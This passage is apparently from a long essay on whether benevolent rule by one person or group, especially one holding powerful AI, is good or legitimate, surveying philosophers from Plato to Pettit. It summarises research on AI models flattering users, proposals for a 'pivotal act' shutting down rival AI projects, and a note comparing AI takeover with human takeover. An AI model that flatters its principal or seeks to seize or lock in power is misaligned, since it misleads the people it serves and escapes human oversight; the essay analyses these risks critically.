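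Growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy, but a mixture of benevolent and malevolent rulers is unlikely to be the main reason. Easterly found in *Benevolent Autocrats* that growth varies far more within a single leader's time in office than between one leader and the next. A leader's intentions can hardly explain both the booms and the slumps during his rule.

These findings are compatible because autocrats as a group may matter a great deal even if observers can learn little about any one of them from ten or twenty years of noisy data. A flourishing economy is therefore weak evidence that the person in power judges well. Growth figures also leave out much of what people need to know about a ruler, including whom he imprisoned.

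### Wrongs that nobody notices

Slave-owning Romans knew well how slaves lived, so better information would not necessarily have corrected their mistake. The philosopher Evan Williams thinks present-day societies are probably in a similar position. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), he defines such a catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society. He gives two arguments that one is happening now.

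One argument is that almost every past society has practised slavery, conquest, torture or some other great wrong, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they couldn't see how many wrongs remained. Williams grants that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects its parents to have got nearly everything right. His own parents, however, grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

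The other argument is that there are many ways to be wrong. A society may be mistaken about abortion, animals, prisons, foreign aid, war or what it owes to future people. If someone is 95 per cent confident about each of 15 independent matters, the chance that she is wrong about at least one is 54 per cent. This figure depends on how the mistakes are related. It would be 5 per cent if being wrong about one matter meant being wrong about all of them, and 75 per cent if no two mistakes could occur together. Some mistakes do exclude each other. For example, a country cannot punish the same crime both too harshly and too leniently.

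For the same reason, a cautious ruler cannot avoid mistakes by doing as little as possible. Fighting too many wars is a mistake, but so is standing by while tyrants massacre people he could have rescued. Williams also mentions mistakes that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can take specific precautions against them.

Williams writes for people who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. People who think a society cannot be wrong by standards it does not hold still have reason to worry, because most of them would accept that a society can do things it would be ashamed of if it thought harder. A well-meaning ruler will probably share most of his society's blind spots, since he learned his morals there.

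### Whether small errors could lose most of the future's value

Some moral mistakes might matter far more in a rich and technologically advanced future than they do now. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with almost no animal suffering. They argue that even this future might achieve only a small part of the value that is possible.

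One way to compare futures is to use gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction is as good as getting the lesser one for certain. A future's value may be like a product of several factors. If five factors each score 0.9 out of 1, the product is 0.59. If one of them drops to 0.1, the average is still 0.74, but the product falls to 0.07. A civilisation could do well on happiness, freedom, peace and knowledge, and still lose most of its value because it got a fifth factor wrong.

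That factor might be the treatment of digital minds, if AI systems come to have experiences that matter. People might own digital minds the way they own software today, and make billions of them miserable or switch them off at will. Or people might give them full voting rights, and because digital minds could multiply quickly, they might soon outvote humans and discard something precious about human life. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that no policy looks safe from every reasonable moral view, and they don't say which of these would be the mistake. They also argue that the citizens might be perfectly content either way. If so, a ruler who asked them whether anything was wrong might not discover the mistake.

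Moorhouse and MacAskill also look at whole families of moral views. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a paradise confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. Views that put a ceiling on value seem easier to satisfy, but most of them also turn out to be hard to satisfy. For example, some count good and bad things separately, so a tiny proportion of suffering in a vast civilisation can spoil the total. They find one kind of view that is easily satisfied, but think it has serious problems, including that it may favour human extinction.

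Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) that their conclusion conflicts with a strong intuition. Almost anyone would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They share this intuition but think it is mistaken. Someone more confident in the intuition than in the theory could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion.

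In the discussion of that summary, Carl Shulman objected that if value depends on many fragile factors, fixing one still leaves the future far short of the best. He would put more effort into protecting futures in which wealth and better reasoning make most things go right, for instance by preventing a whimsical permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors, since almost any effort would fall short if there were a hundred but might not if there were five. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of 2026, another reader asked why anyone should aim at a tiny target they will probably miss instead of working for reliable improvements. Moorhouse stressed in the same thread that a future with a minute fraction of the possible value could still be vastly better than the present.

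How much an honest moral mistake matters therefore depends partly on which view is right. A kind ruler who gives everyone a long, free and happy life has done nearly everything that counts if an easily satisfied view is correct, but has almost certainly missed most of what counts if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right. But a ruler who allowed billions of animals or digital minds to suffer would have done something terrible according to many views of either kind.

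### Why lock-in raises the cost of a mistake

Governments often make moral mistakes, and later governments undo some of them. Under lock-in, there may be no later government to do so. A permanent ruler therefore has to be much wiser than a temporary one to do no more harm. To use invented numbers, if an ordinary government has a 60 per cent chance of committing a grave injustice, and its successors would end it after 50 years on average, the expected harm is 30 years of injustice. A much wiser ruler might have only a 10 per cent chance of committing it, but if his decision lasted a thousand years, the expected harm would be 100 years. To match the ordinary government, he would have to bring his chance of error down to 3 per cent.

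Well-meaning people can have good reasons for making a decision permanent. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Congress wanted to stop Southern states from leaving the Union, and the amendment might have prevented the Civil War. The states never ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. A kind ruler who fears a cruel successor would be under similar pressure to make his own laws permanent.

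Permanence protects good laws too, and few people would want the ban on slavery to come up for renewal every ten years. But that ban frees people to speak and vote, which makes it easier to discover other mistakes, while a permanent rule about which religion to teach would make it harder. Williams suggests that legislatures let most laws expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

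Some choices might be hard to reverse, even for a ruler who wanted to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI could speed up industry so much that people start to settle other star systems within decades or even years. The first settlers could then claim almost all the resources humanity will ever reach. If a ruler divided these resources badly, it might be impossible to get them back a century later.

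### How many power-holders, and how alike

If any one person is likely to be wrong about something important, sharing power among more people might help. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explores this with a simple model of three types of power-holder. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want to use the same distant resources for something incompatible with that. "Easygoers" care mostly about life in this galaxy, so they sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply. Bodhisattvas and rivals then divide those galaxies, and the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value, where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

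Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler is almost certainly neither, so the distant galaxies go to waste. The chance of including at least one bodhisattva rises with the number of power-holders, until the expected share settles at a half. The model can also include "destroyers", any one of whom would make everything worthless. The last column assumes one destroyer per 100,000 people.

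| Power-holders | Expected share of value | Share with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | below 0.01% |

People who would destroy everything matter only if one person could do it alone, which Forethought considers fairly unlikely. On these considerations alone, Forethought estimates that the best number of people to share power is between 10,000 and a million. It thinks the best number is probably higher, because the model leaves out unfairness and the fact that power grabs tend to select for bad people.

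Larger groups can also pay for things that everyone values a little. If each person values a unit spent on a shared good at a thousandth of a unit spent on himself, and everyone contributes one unit, the deal breaks even at a thousand people. With more people than that, everyone benefits. Forethought also expects debate to improve when power-holders have equals who disagree with them, though it thinks most of this gain comes from having ten to a hundred people in charge instead of one.

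All of this assumes that the power-holders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from around the world. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. If a thousand power-holders came from ten circles, and everyone in each circle thought identically, they would count as only ten people in the model, and the expected share would drop from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Adding more colleagues from the same company would therefore do little to correct its founder's moral mistakes.

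The results also depend on a guess about how rare bodhisattvas are, which Forethought puts anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. If it were one in four, a single ruler would have a fair chance of being one, and adding thousands of others would gain little. The model also assigns almost no value to having a kind easygoer in power, which is reasonable only if most of the value at stake lies in distant galaxies. Despite these doubts, when good judgement is rare and hard to recognise, a varied group is still more likely than one person to include somebody who has it.

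### Whether AI advisers would cure both kinds of error

A ruler with superhuman AI might seem not to need honest officials or colleagues with different views. AI systems with satellite images could have measured every Chinese county's harvest within days, so Mao's government would have had no excuse for using two-year-old figures. An AI system has no career to protect. It could also give the ruler the best case for every moral view, and he might sometimes change his mind, as some believers in conspiracy theories did after talking to GPT-4. Seth Herd, who thinks secure power would improve most rulers, expects a superintelligent adviser to be honest unless its owner orders it to flatter him. He thinks few rulers would give that order, partly because they would remember giving it.

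But AI systems have already learned to flatter people without any such order. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it praised users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other training that had kept flattery in check. People like agreement, so a system trained on their approval learns to agree. An AI trained on a ruler's approval could learn to flatter him even if he didn't want it to.

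Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and ones that challenged them as biased. A ruler looking for the most objective AI adviser might therefore choose the one that agreed with him.

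Requiring the AI to tell the truth would not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) models a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with him. The user could become confident of something false even when the chatbot stated only facts, because it selected which facts to mention. Warning him about flattery reduced the danger but did not remove it. This is a mathematical result about an imaginary user, and the experiments tested chatbots that are now old. Developers can train AI to flatter less, and a ruler who cared about the truth could insist on it.

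The ruler would still choose which questions to ask. If he has never wondered whether digital minds can suffer, he may ask how to make them cheaper and get an accurate answer about cost. A good adviser would bring up suffering without being asked, but an intent-aligned AI does so only if its controller wants to hear about such things. The ruler can also ignore the advice he gets, as Mao ignored Peng Dehuai.

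An adviser that does raise moral questions will influence the answers, because someone has to decide which arguments it presents first and how strongly it puts them. An AI trained by libertarians and one trained by Confucians could both be honest and still lead the same ruler to different conclusions. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with AI models. They found that training a model to persuade could make it considerably more persuasive, and that the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make its claims less accurate. These conversations were short, whereas a ruler might talk to the same adviser every day for decades.

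AI advisers are likely to help more with facts than with values. If an AI forecasts a harvest, people can check the forecast by weighing the crop, and developers can use the result to train a better system. Moral questions have no agreed answers to train on. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse sees no reason in principle why AI could not reason about morality as people do. But he thinks it is reasonable to worry that AI might learn something that looks like moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear.

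If a ruler's AI advisers were all copies of the same system, he could consult a million of them and still get only one opinion. To get real disagreement, he would need advisers that different people had trained for different purposes, and he would have to keep them even when he disliked their advice.

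## Whether good rule without consent is still wrong

Suppose a ruler has good values, keeps them for decades and judges well about facts and morality. Her AI systems run the economy and the army and obey only her. She has made everyone rich, and she hurt nobody on her way to power. People may criticise her in public or leave the country, but they cannot remove her.

People ruled well without their consent could still object that nobody gave their ruler the right to rule them. Some philosophers think this objection would be justified however good the government was. Others think people governed that well would have nothing to complain about.

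### Rule by the wise

In the fourth century BC, Plato made the classic case for a ruler like this in the *Republic*. He compared a democratic city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf and short-sighted. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. Plato wanted cities to give power to philosophers who understood what was good. They would study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, spend fifteen years in lesser offices and start to rule at fifty. They would own no private property and regard ruling as a duty, so they would have little to gain from abusing their power.

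A navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers usually choose the destination. Plato would have answered that his philosophers also knew which destination was worth reaching. Karl Popper, a fierce modern critic of Plato, thought it more useful to ask how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

Isaiah Berlin blamed the worst crimes of the twentieth century on confidence like Plato's that a perfect society is possible. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (1994), he argued that someone who believes he can create such a society will think any sacrifice is justified. He assumes that only stupid or wicked people could resist, so he tries persuasion, then restrictive laws, and finally terror. Berlin thought the underlying belief was false because the things people value conflict with one another. Complete liberty would let the strong prey on the weak, and justice sometimes rules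 out mercy, so people have to give up some of one value to get some of another.

A wise ruler could agree with all of this and not be a fanatic. But if Berlin is right, her wisdom gives her a weaker claim to rule than Plato thought. There may be several defensible ways to balance liberty against equality, and she could not work out which one to choose for her subjects just by knowing more than they do.

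### Kant and Mill on the good despot

Immanuel Kant objected to benevolent rule even when it succeeds. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he argued that nobody may force another person to be happy in a way that person has not chosen. If a government treats its people as a father treats his children, they depend on the ruler's judgement about how they should be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because the subjects have no rights. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains that he contrasted it with patriotic government, in which the ruler treats citizens as people who can decide for themselves what makes them happy.

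Kant set a weak standard for consent, however. He considered a law just if a whole people could agree to it, even if they would refuse if asked. He also thought that subjects had to obey laws that made them unhappy. He gave the vote only to men who supported themselves through their own property or skill, which included wig-makers but not barbers. A ruler who made fair laws and let people pursue happiness in their own way could satisfy much of Kant's objection to paternal government without ever holding a vote.

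John Stuart Mill was more worried about what good despotism does to the people who live under it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He pointed out that such a despot would have to be all-seeing, with accurate information about every branch of government in every district. Even with such a despot, he argued, the result would be "one man of superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of a mentally passive people. Mill meant this despot as an extravagant assumption, but the description fairly fits a ruler with superhuman AI.

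Mill thought few people would think hard about public affairs if their thinking could never make a difference. They would also stop caring about their country, since people come to care about things by acting for them. He even thought a good despot does more damage than a bad one in an advanced country, because comfort weakens people's will to resist. In his view, two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans too passive to rebel against the cruelty of Tiberius.

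This prediction about results could be wrong, since people who no longer had to work might put their energy into science, art or local clubs. Mill himself accepted a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if the dictator used all his power to remove obstacles to freedom. He also defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided it improved them. A ruler advised by superhuman AI might say that all her subjects are in that position compared with her.

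### Pettit's argument about domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that good despotism is objectionable even if it has no bad effects. He draws on a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, where a free person was someone who had no master. Domination, in this tradition, means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defends an argument that runs roughly as follows:

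1. A person is free in a choice only if every option is open to her, including those she does not want.
2. The options must also stay open whatever anyone else wants her to do.
3. If someone can close an option whenever he likes, she has it only with his permission. He dominates her, even if he never closes it.
4. A kindly slave master has this power over his slaves, so they are not free, however much he lets them do.
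5. A benevolent ruler whom nobody can check has the same kind of power over her subjects.
6. Her benevolence therefore does not make them free.

The first premise comes from Berlin. If freedom meant only being able to do what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit defends the second premise similarly. If freedom required only that nobody interfere, a slave could free himself by flattering his master until the master left him alone. Pettit finds both conclusions absurd. He concludes that a person is free only if nobody interferes with him and nobody has the power to do so.

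Berlin did not take this second step. Pettit quotes him as saying there is "no necessary connection" between individual liberty and democratic rule. On Berlin's view of freedom, people could be very free under an absolute ruler who left them alone.

Not all interference is domination. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen, 2023) uses Pettit's example of someone who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When he asks for a drink that evening and she refuses, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. Pettit thinks a government can tax and punish people without dominating them if they share equal control over what it does. Someone who loses a vote under such a system can put the loss down to bad luck, whereas a loss under an unchecked ruler is the result of another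 person's will.

Pettit's test for domination between citizens is whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time dominates her even if he lets her speak. A powerful person cannot end the domination by deciding not to use the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes the republican aim as making a master less of a master, rather than a better person.

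### The gentle giant

Critics reply that an unused power takes away no freedom if its holder is very unlikely to use it. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold a view like this. As Moen explains, they consider a person free to do something if nobody prevents it, and they measure her overall freedom by the range of actions she can combine, taking into account how likely others are to stop her.

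This gives them an answer to the example of the flattering slave. Kramer imagines a bully called Barry who lets Ernest eat an apple only if Ernest grovels to him first. Ernest cannot both eat the apple and keep his dignity, so Barry has already made him less free. A master who demanded no grovelling would not restrict Ernest in this way.

Kramer also imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to overpower everyone but prefers to live alone, gathering food and meditating. Simpson (2017) writes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Kramer thinks the giant dominates other people without making them any less free.

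Lovett and Pettit (2019) answer in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that they care about probability too, but that people should be as safe as possible even if someone powerful turns against them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI-backed ruler has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to silence her critics, and that she would certainly succeed. Suppose also that an elected president has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to do so, but that courts and voters would stop him 95 per cent of the time. The critics have a 1 per cent chance of being silenced in either country. Based on that chance alone, Carter and Kramer would have little reason to prefer one country to the other, while Pettit would prefer the one with the president.

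Someone who cares only about being able to speak may side with Carter and Kramer. But the ruler's figure is harder to check, because it depends on what is in her mind, whereas outsiders can see how often courts have blocked past presidents. Her figure also has to stay low for as long as she rules. If she had a one in a thousand chance of turning hostile each year, she would have about a 39 per cent chance of doing so within 500 years. A permanent ruler is therefore a serious threat to freedom on either view, unless her goodwill is almost perfectly stable.

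### Whether anyone can escape domination

Simpson argues that Pettit sets a standard that nobody can meet. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could do it alone. If all three are kind, the slave is safe only because they choose not to combine against him. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, since a few neighbours could overpower almost anyone.

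Pettit relies on citizens to resist a government that tries to dominate them. Simpson replies that citizens strong enough to do this are also strong enough to crush any individual. So if other people's good intentions never count as protection, nobody can ever be free. He concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit respond with the example of a woman who jogs through a park. Two strangers who each want to attack her cannot do it together until they know of each other's wishes and have a plan, and asking around is risky. Most groups therefore lack the ability to attack anyone, although they could acquire it. But some groups already have it. White customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could count on one another to throw out a black visitor, so they dominated him even if they let him stay. Moen objects that everyone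 still depends on others to some extent, because the social norms that protect people can change.

Simpson is probably right that no set of institutions can remove this dependence. But the ruler with obedient AI does not have to find accomplices or learn what anyone else wants. Her subjects rely on one person not to change her mind, while in a democracy millions of people would have to join forces against the citizens. Simpson remarks in passing that machines might someday protect people without depending on anyone's will, but that would help the ruler's subjects only if she could not retrain the machines.

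### Inequality as the real complaint

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has misdescribed what is wrong with having a kindly master. In his *Replies* to critics, Kolodny calls concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" that includes a wish to be insulated from invasion. He argues instead that people have a claim not to be anyone's inferior, as Wilson (2024) explains in *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's book of the same name. In his view, people become inferior when others have more power, authority or regard than they do.

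Many inequalities of this kind are harmless. A referee has authority over the players for ninety minutes, but the rest of the week they may be his equals, or one of them may be his boss. Kolodny thinks inequality matters less when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, or when the people involved are equals in some other important relationship. Citizens can accept having officials above them if they have equal opportunities to influence who holds office and what officials do. The AI-backed ruler gives her subjects no such opportunities.

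Pettit replies that on Kolodny's account people are subordinate only if the inequality registers in how they think or behave. Apparently, then, either the ruler could end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse her power, or her subjects could by refusing to submit. Pettit thinks that someone can be under another's power without knowing it, and learn only later that he was not free. This difference matters for AI systems with hidden loyalties. If a company executive secretly controlled a country's AI systems, Pettit could say that he dominated the citizens before anyone found out, while Kolodny might have to say that they were not yet subordinate to him. But Kolodny's account seems to explain better why the ruler's subjects might feel insulted even if they were certain that she would never interfere.

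### Estlund on knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund agrees with Plato that political questions can have right and wrong answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. But he denies that knowing better gives anyone authority. A doctor may be right that a patient needs an operation, but being right does not entitle the doctor to operate if the patient refuses.

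Estlund holds that nobody has legitimate power over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. "Qualified" means roughly "reasonable", so a ruler would not need the agreement of a sadist or of someone who refused to consider any argument. She would not need everyone's actual consent either. But she could not base her authority on the truth of Catholicism, even if Catholicism were true, because some reasonable people reject it.

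Estlund applies the same test to claims of wisdom. Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes, but reasonable people could suspect that the educated share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good, even if nobody can identify those biases. Subjects could suspect the same of a ruler and her AI advisers. Even an excellent record of forecasting harvests would not rule out biases about how the harvest should be used. Estlund thinks democracy can pass his test because it treats nobody as wiser than anyone else and still tends to make better decisions than chance would.

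How much Estlund's requirement constrains a ruler depends on who counts as qualified. It would not constrain her if she could dismiss everyone who rejected her authority as unreasonable. But if nearly everyone counted, democracy might fail the requirement too, because thoughtful anarchists reject democracy. Estlund needs a standard between these extremes, and people who disagree about politics are likely to disagree about it.

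### Brennan and Arneson on judging by results

Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that a political system is more like a hammer than a work of art, so people should use whichever system works best. He asks readers to imagine a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts someone. He argues that the defendant has a right not to suffer because of such a careless decision. In Brennan's view, voters who know almost nothing about politics treat their fellow citizens the same way, since everyone has to live under the government they choose.

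Brennan accepts Estlund's point that knowledge does not entitle anyone to rule, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling. This supports his proposals to give better-informed citizens more influence. It gives much less support to rule by one person, because excluding incompetent people from power does not justify giving all of it to one person.

Richard Arneson, another philosopher, goes further and denies that anyone has a basic right to a share of political power. Voting is partly a way of controlling other people's lives, and he thinks such control needs to be justified by its results. In his view, the best system is the one that best protects people's important rights and interests over time. He expects this to be democracy in most modern conditions, but he thinks that if an unelected government did better, its subjects would have no grounds to object to being ruled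 without a vote.

Many people would hesitate to accept the same reasoning in a marriage. If a husband makes every financial decision and his wife ends up richer than if they had decided together, she could still reasonably object. Arneson can reply that having a say in one's own life is itself an important interest, so a full account of the results would include her loss. This is a good reply, but it brings him closer to his opponents, because they would then disagree mainly about how much the loss matters and whether enough money could make up for it.

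### The ruler whom nobody can remove

The table shows what each philosopher would be likely to object to in the AI-backed ruler's government, and what might meet the objection.

| Philosopher | Likely objection | What might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | She may be deciding how adults should be happy | Secure rights to live as they choose |
| Mill | Her subjects have little reason to think about public affairs | A real share in governing |
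| Pettit | They speak and travel only with her permission | Equal control over her government |
| Carter and Kramer | None, if she is very unlikely to interfere | Evidence that this is so |
| Kolodny | She is everyone's superior | Equal influence, or perhaps easy escape |
| Estlund | Reasonable people could reject her authority | A procedure they could all accept |
| Brennan and Arneson | None, if no other system would do better | Evidence that this is so |

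Mill considered a very similar ruler, who allows a free press and even elected councils but keeps the final say. He thought most of the public would eventually oppose something she wanted. She would then have to either give way, and so stop being a despot, or refuse and face a lasting conflict that Mill expected her to lose. But he was writing about monarchs who needed human soldiers and officials. A ruler with an obedient AI army could let people protest for centuries without giving way.

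The right to emigrate would help if the ruler did not control the whole world. Kolodny thinks that inequality matters less when people can escape it, and a ruler who had to compete for residents would have some reason to listen to them. But she could close the border whenever she liked, and even if she left it open, staying would be weak evidence of consent. David Hume compared it to staying on a ship after being carried aboard asleep, when the only way to leave is to jump into the sea.

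Hong Kong under British rule resembled this case in some ways, though its governors answered to an elected government in London and so had less freedom than the imaginary ruler. London appointed the governor, and until 1991 residents could not directly elect any member of the legislature. But the city grew rich, its newspapers were lively and people could leave. In 1984 Britain agreed to hand the territory to China without giving residents a vote. Many of their freedoms survived the 1997 handover, but after China imposed a national security law in 2020, police raided the newspaper *Apple Daily*, and it closed the following year. Residents had enjoyed good government for decades without gaining the power to keep it. Arneson could count their later losses as bad results, but few people looking only at the results in 1980 would have predicted those losses.

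The ruler could try to gain consent by holding a single vote at the start on whether to make her position permanent. But Kant argued that nobody can sign away all his rights, because the contract would take away his right to make contracts and so cancel itself. Children born after the vote would also not have consented to her rule.

She could do better by holding regular elections and promising to leave if she lost. If her subjects are as content as the example assumes, they will probably keep her, and she gives up very little. If they would vote her out, she is ruling against their considered wishes, and it is harder to claim that she does so for their sake. Her best answer is that one bad election could put a demagogue in permanent control of the same AI systems. That is a serious worry, but it is a better reason to set limits before the election on what any government can do with those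 systems than for her to keep unlimited control of them.

An illegitimate ruler can still be better than some alternatives. If the only alternative were a war that killed millions, her subjects might be right to prefer her. They would have good reason to obey her laws against murder in any case. They could still ask her to give up power as soon as it was safe. On Arneson's view, she would owe them this only if the results would be at least as good as if she stayed in power.

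### The One Ring

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, applied this reasoning to AI projects in the essay *AI centralization and the One Ring*. In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the One Ring gives its owner enough power to control the world, and several wise characters refuse to take it. Cotton-Barratt compares the Ring to a single AI project that gets so far ahead that it could take over.

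Cotton-Barratt argues that a central AI project would be partly illegitimate whatever its leaders intended, because everyone else would suddenly live at its mercy. Like Pettit, he compares their position to that of a slave with a benevolent master. His argument applies even to a project run by people who hate autocracy, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned AI could strengthen. Cotton-Barratt thinks a coalition of many countries would be better, but it would still need its citizens' support, and they might not have time to give it if AI improved very quickly. A central project could also license its models to many companies, although whoever controlled the licences would still have a great deal of power.

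Cotton-Barratt contrasts taking control with gaining influence legitimately, such as by persuading people or selling them things they want. But a company that earned all its money honestly could end up with as much power as one that staged a coup. Everyone else would still depend on its goodwill. Pettit objects to that power itself, even if the company wronged fewer people in gaining it.

The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project might be the best option, since competing projects could find it hard to agree on safety standards. But he would trust a decision to build one much more if the people making it recognised that they were doing something partly wrong. Such people would be more likely to have looked hard for alternatives and to take care afterwards. Anyone can express regret, so outsiders would learn more from what the project's leaders had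 done, such as which less centralised plans they had tried and whether they had let critics examine their reasons for rejecting them.

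## The argument for letting the right people take control first

Someone can agree with Cotton-Barratt that taking control of the most powerful AI is partly wrong, and still think that careful people should do it. A decent official may stay in a bad government for the same reason, to keep the job from someone worse. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some person or group will gain decisive control of powerful AI.
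2. If careful, well-meaning people do not, someone worse will.
3. The careful people can get there first without making a disaster more likely.
4. They would use their control well, or give it up once the danger had passed.
5. Spreading the power widely would be more dangerous than letting them hold it.

Different people have defended different parts of this argument. Seth Herd expects the leading project to sabotage its competitors, which would leave one person or a small group in control, and he thinks most people would use secure power well. Fear of worse rivals has helped start AI companies. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders later worried about OpenAI.

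The idea that a careful team could win safely appears in proposals for a "pivotal act", in which the first team to build safe, powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Supporters use the term strictly, and according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, an invention that merely adds to a large pool of useful work does not count. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes the idea, reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI companies to shut down their rivals by force.

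The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given reasons to fear a world in which nobody is in charge. He argues that a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, could prevent arms races that rival powers cannot stop. He also proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, explains as the possibility that there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. But Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, so his reasoning does not favour private control.

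### Whether anyone has to win

People who expect somebody to gain decisive control can make it happen by acting on that forecast. Suppose a careful group is deciding whether to race for control, and scores possible futures from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

| Who gains control | Value | Chance if the group stays out | Chance if it races |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful group | 60 | 0% | 45% |
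| A worse rival | 20 | 60% | 45% |
| Nobody | 80 | 40% | 10% |

The expected value is 44 whether or not the group races. The group would rule three times as well as its rival, but racing gains nothing because two thirds of the group's chance of winning comes from futures in which nobody would have ruled if it had not raced. If a world without a ruler were violent and worth only 30, the expected value would be 39 with racing and 24 without it. The decision therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it would be to leave power spread out.

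### Rivals who reason the same way

Suppose the heads of five AI projects each believe that they are careful and the other four are reckless. Each can make the same argument for taking control first. At most one of them can be right, and since nearly everyone rates their own morals above average, their confidence does little to show which one, if any, it is.

One of the five groups may still be right that it should take control first. If torturers ran four of the projects, the group running the fifth would have a good reason to want to win. But it would need evidence that outsiders could check, such as a record of accepting limits that the others had refused.

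One commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* suggested that good people need not race one another, because each should be equally happy for any other good person to win, and that a norm against taking control would restrain only people who follow norms. If so, the head of a project who only wants a good outcome should be willing to merge with an equally careful rival and work under its leader, which is a useful test of their motives. The suggestion works less well as a rule for society, because people who wrongly think they are good would also feel free to take control.

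People can be right that a rival has bad values and still misjudge how close that rival is to winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project.

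### When the rival is an AI

The careful group might also fear a takeover by an AI with goals of its own. Many people assume that almost any human ruler would be better than such an AI. Davidson (2025) leans towards the opposite view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note.

Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful and kind, and can watch them far more closely than parents can watch a child. But a person or an AI that seizes power is probably worse than average. Such a person would be more likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI.

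If an AI took over, its developers must have failed to make it obedient, but they might have partly succeeded in giving it good values. Davidson also expects an AI to make fewer stupid mistakes. His main worry is that if future AI systems learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, they may come to care about finishing tasks efficiently and fill the future with activity that is worthless to people.

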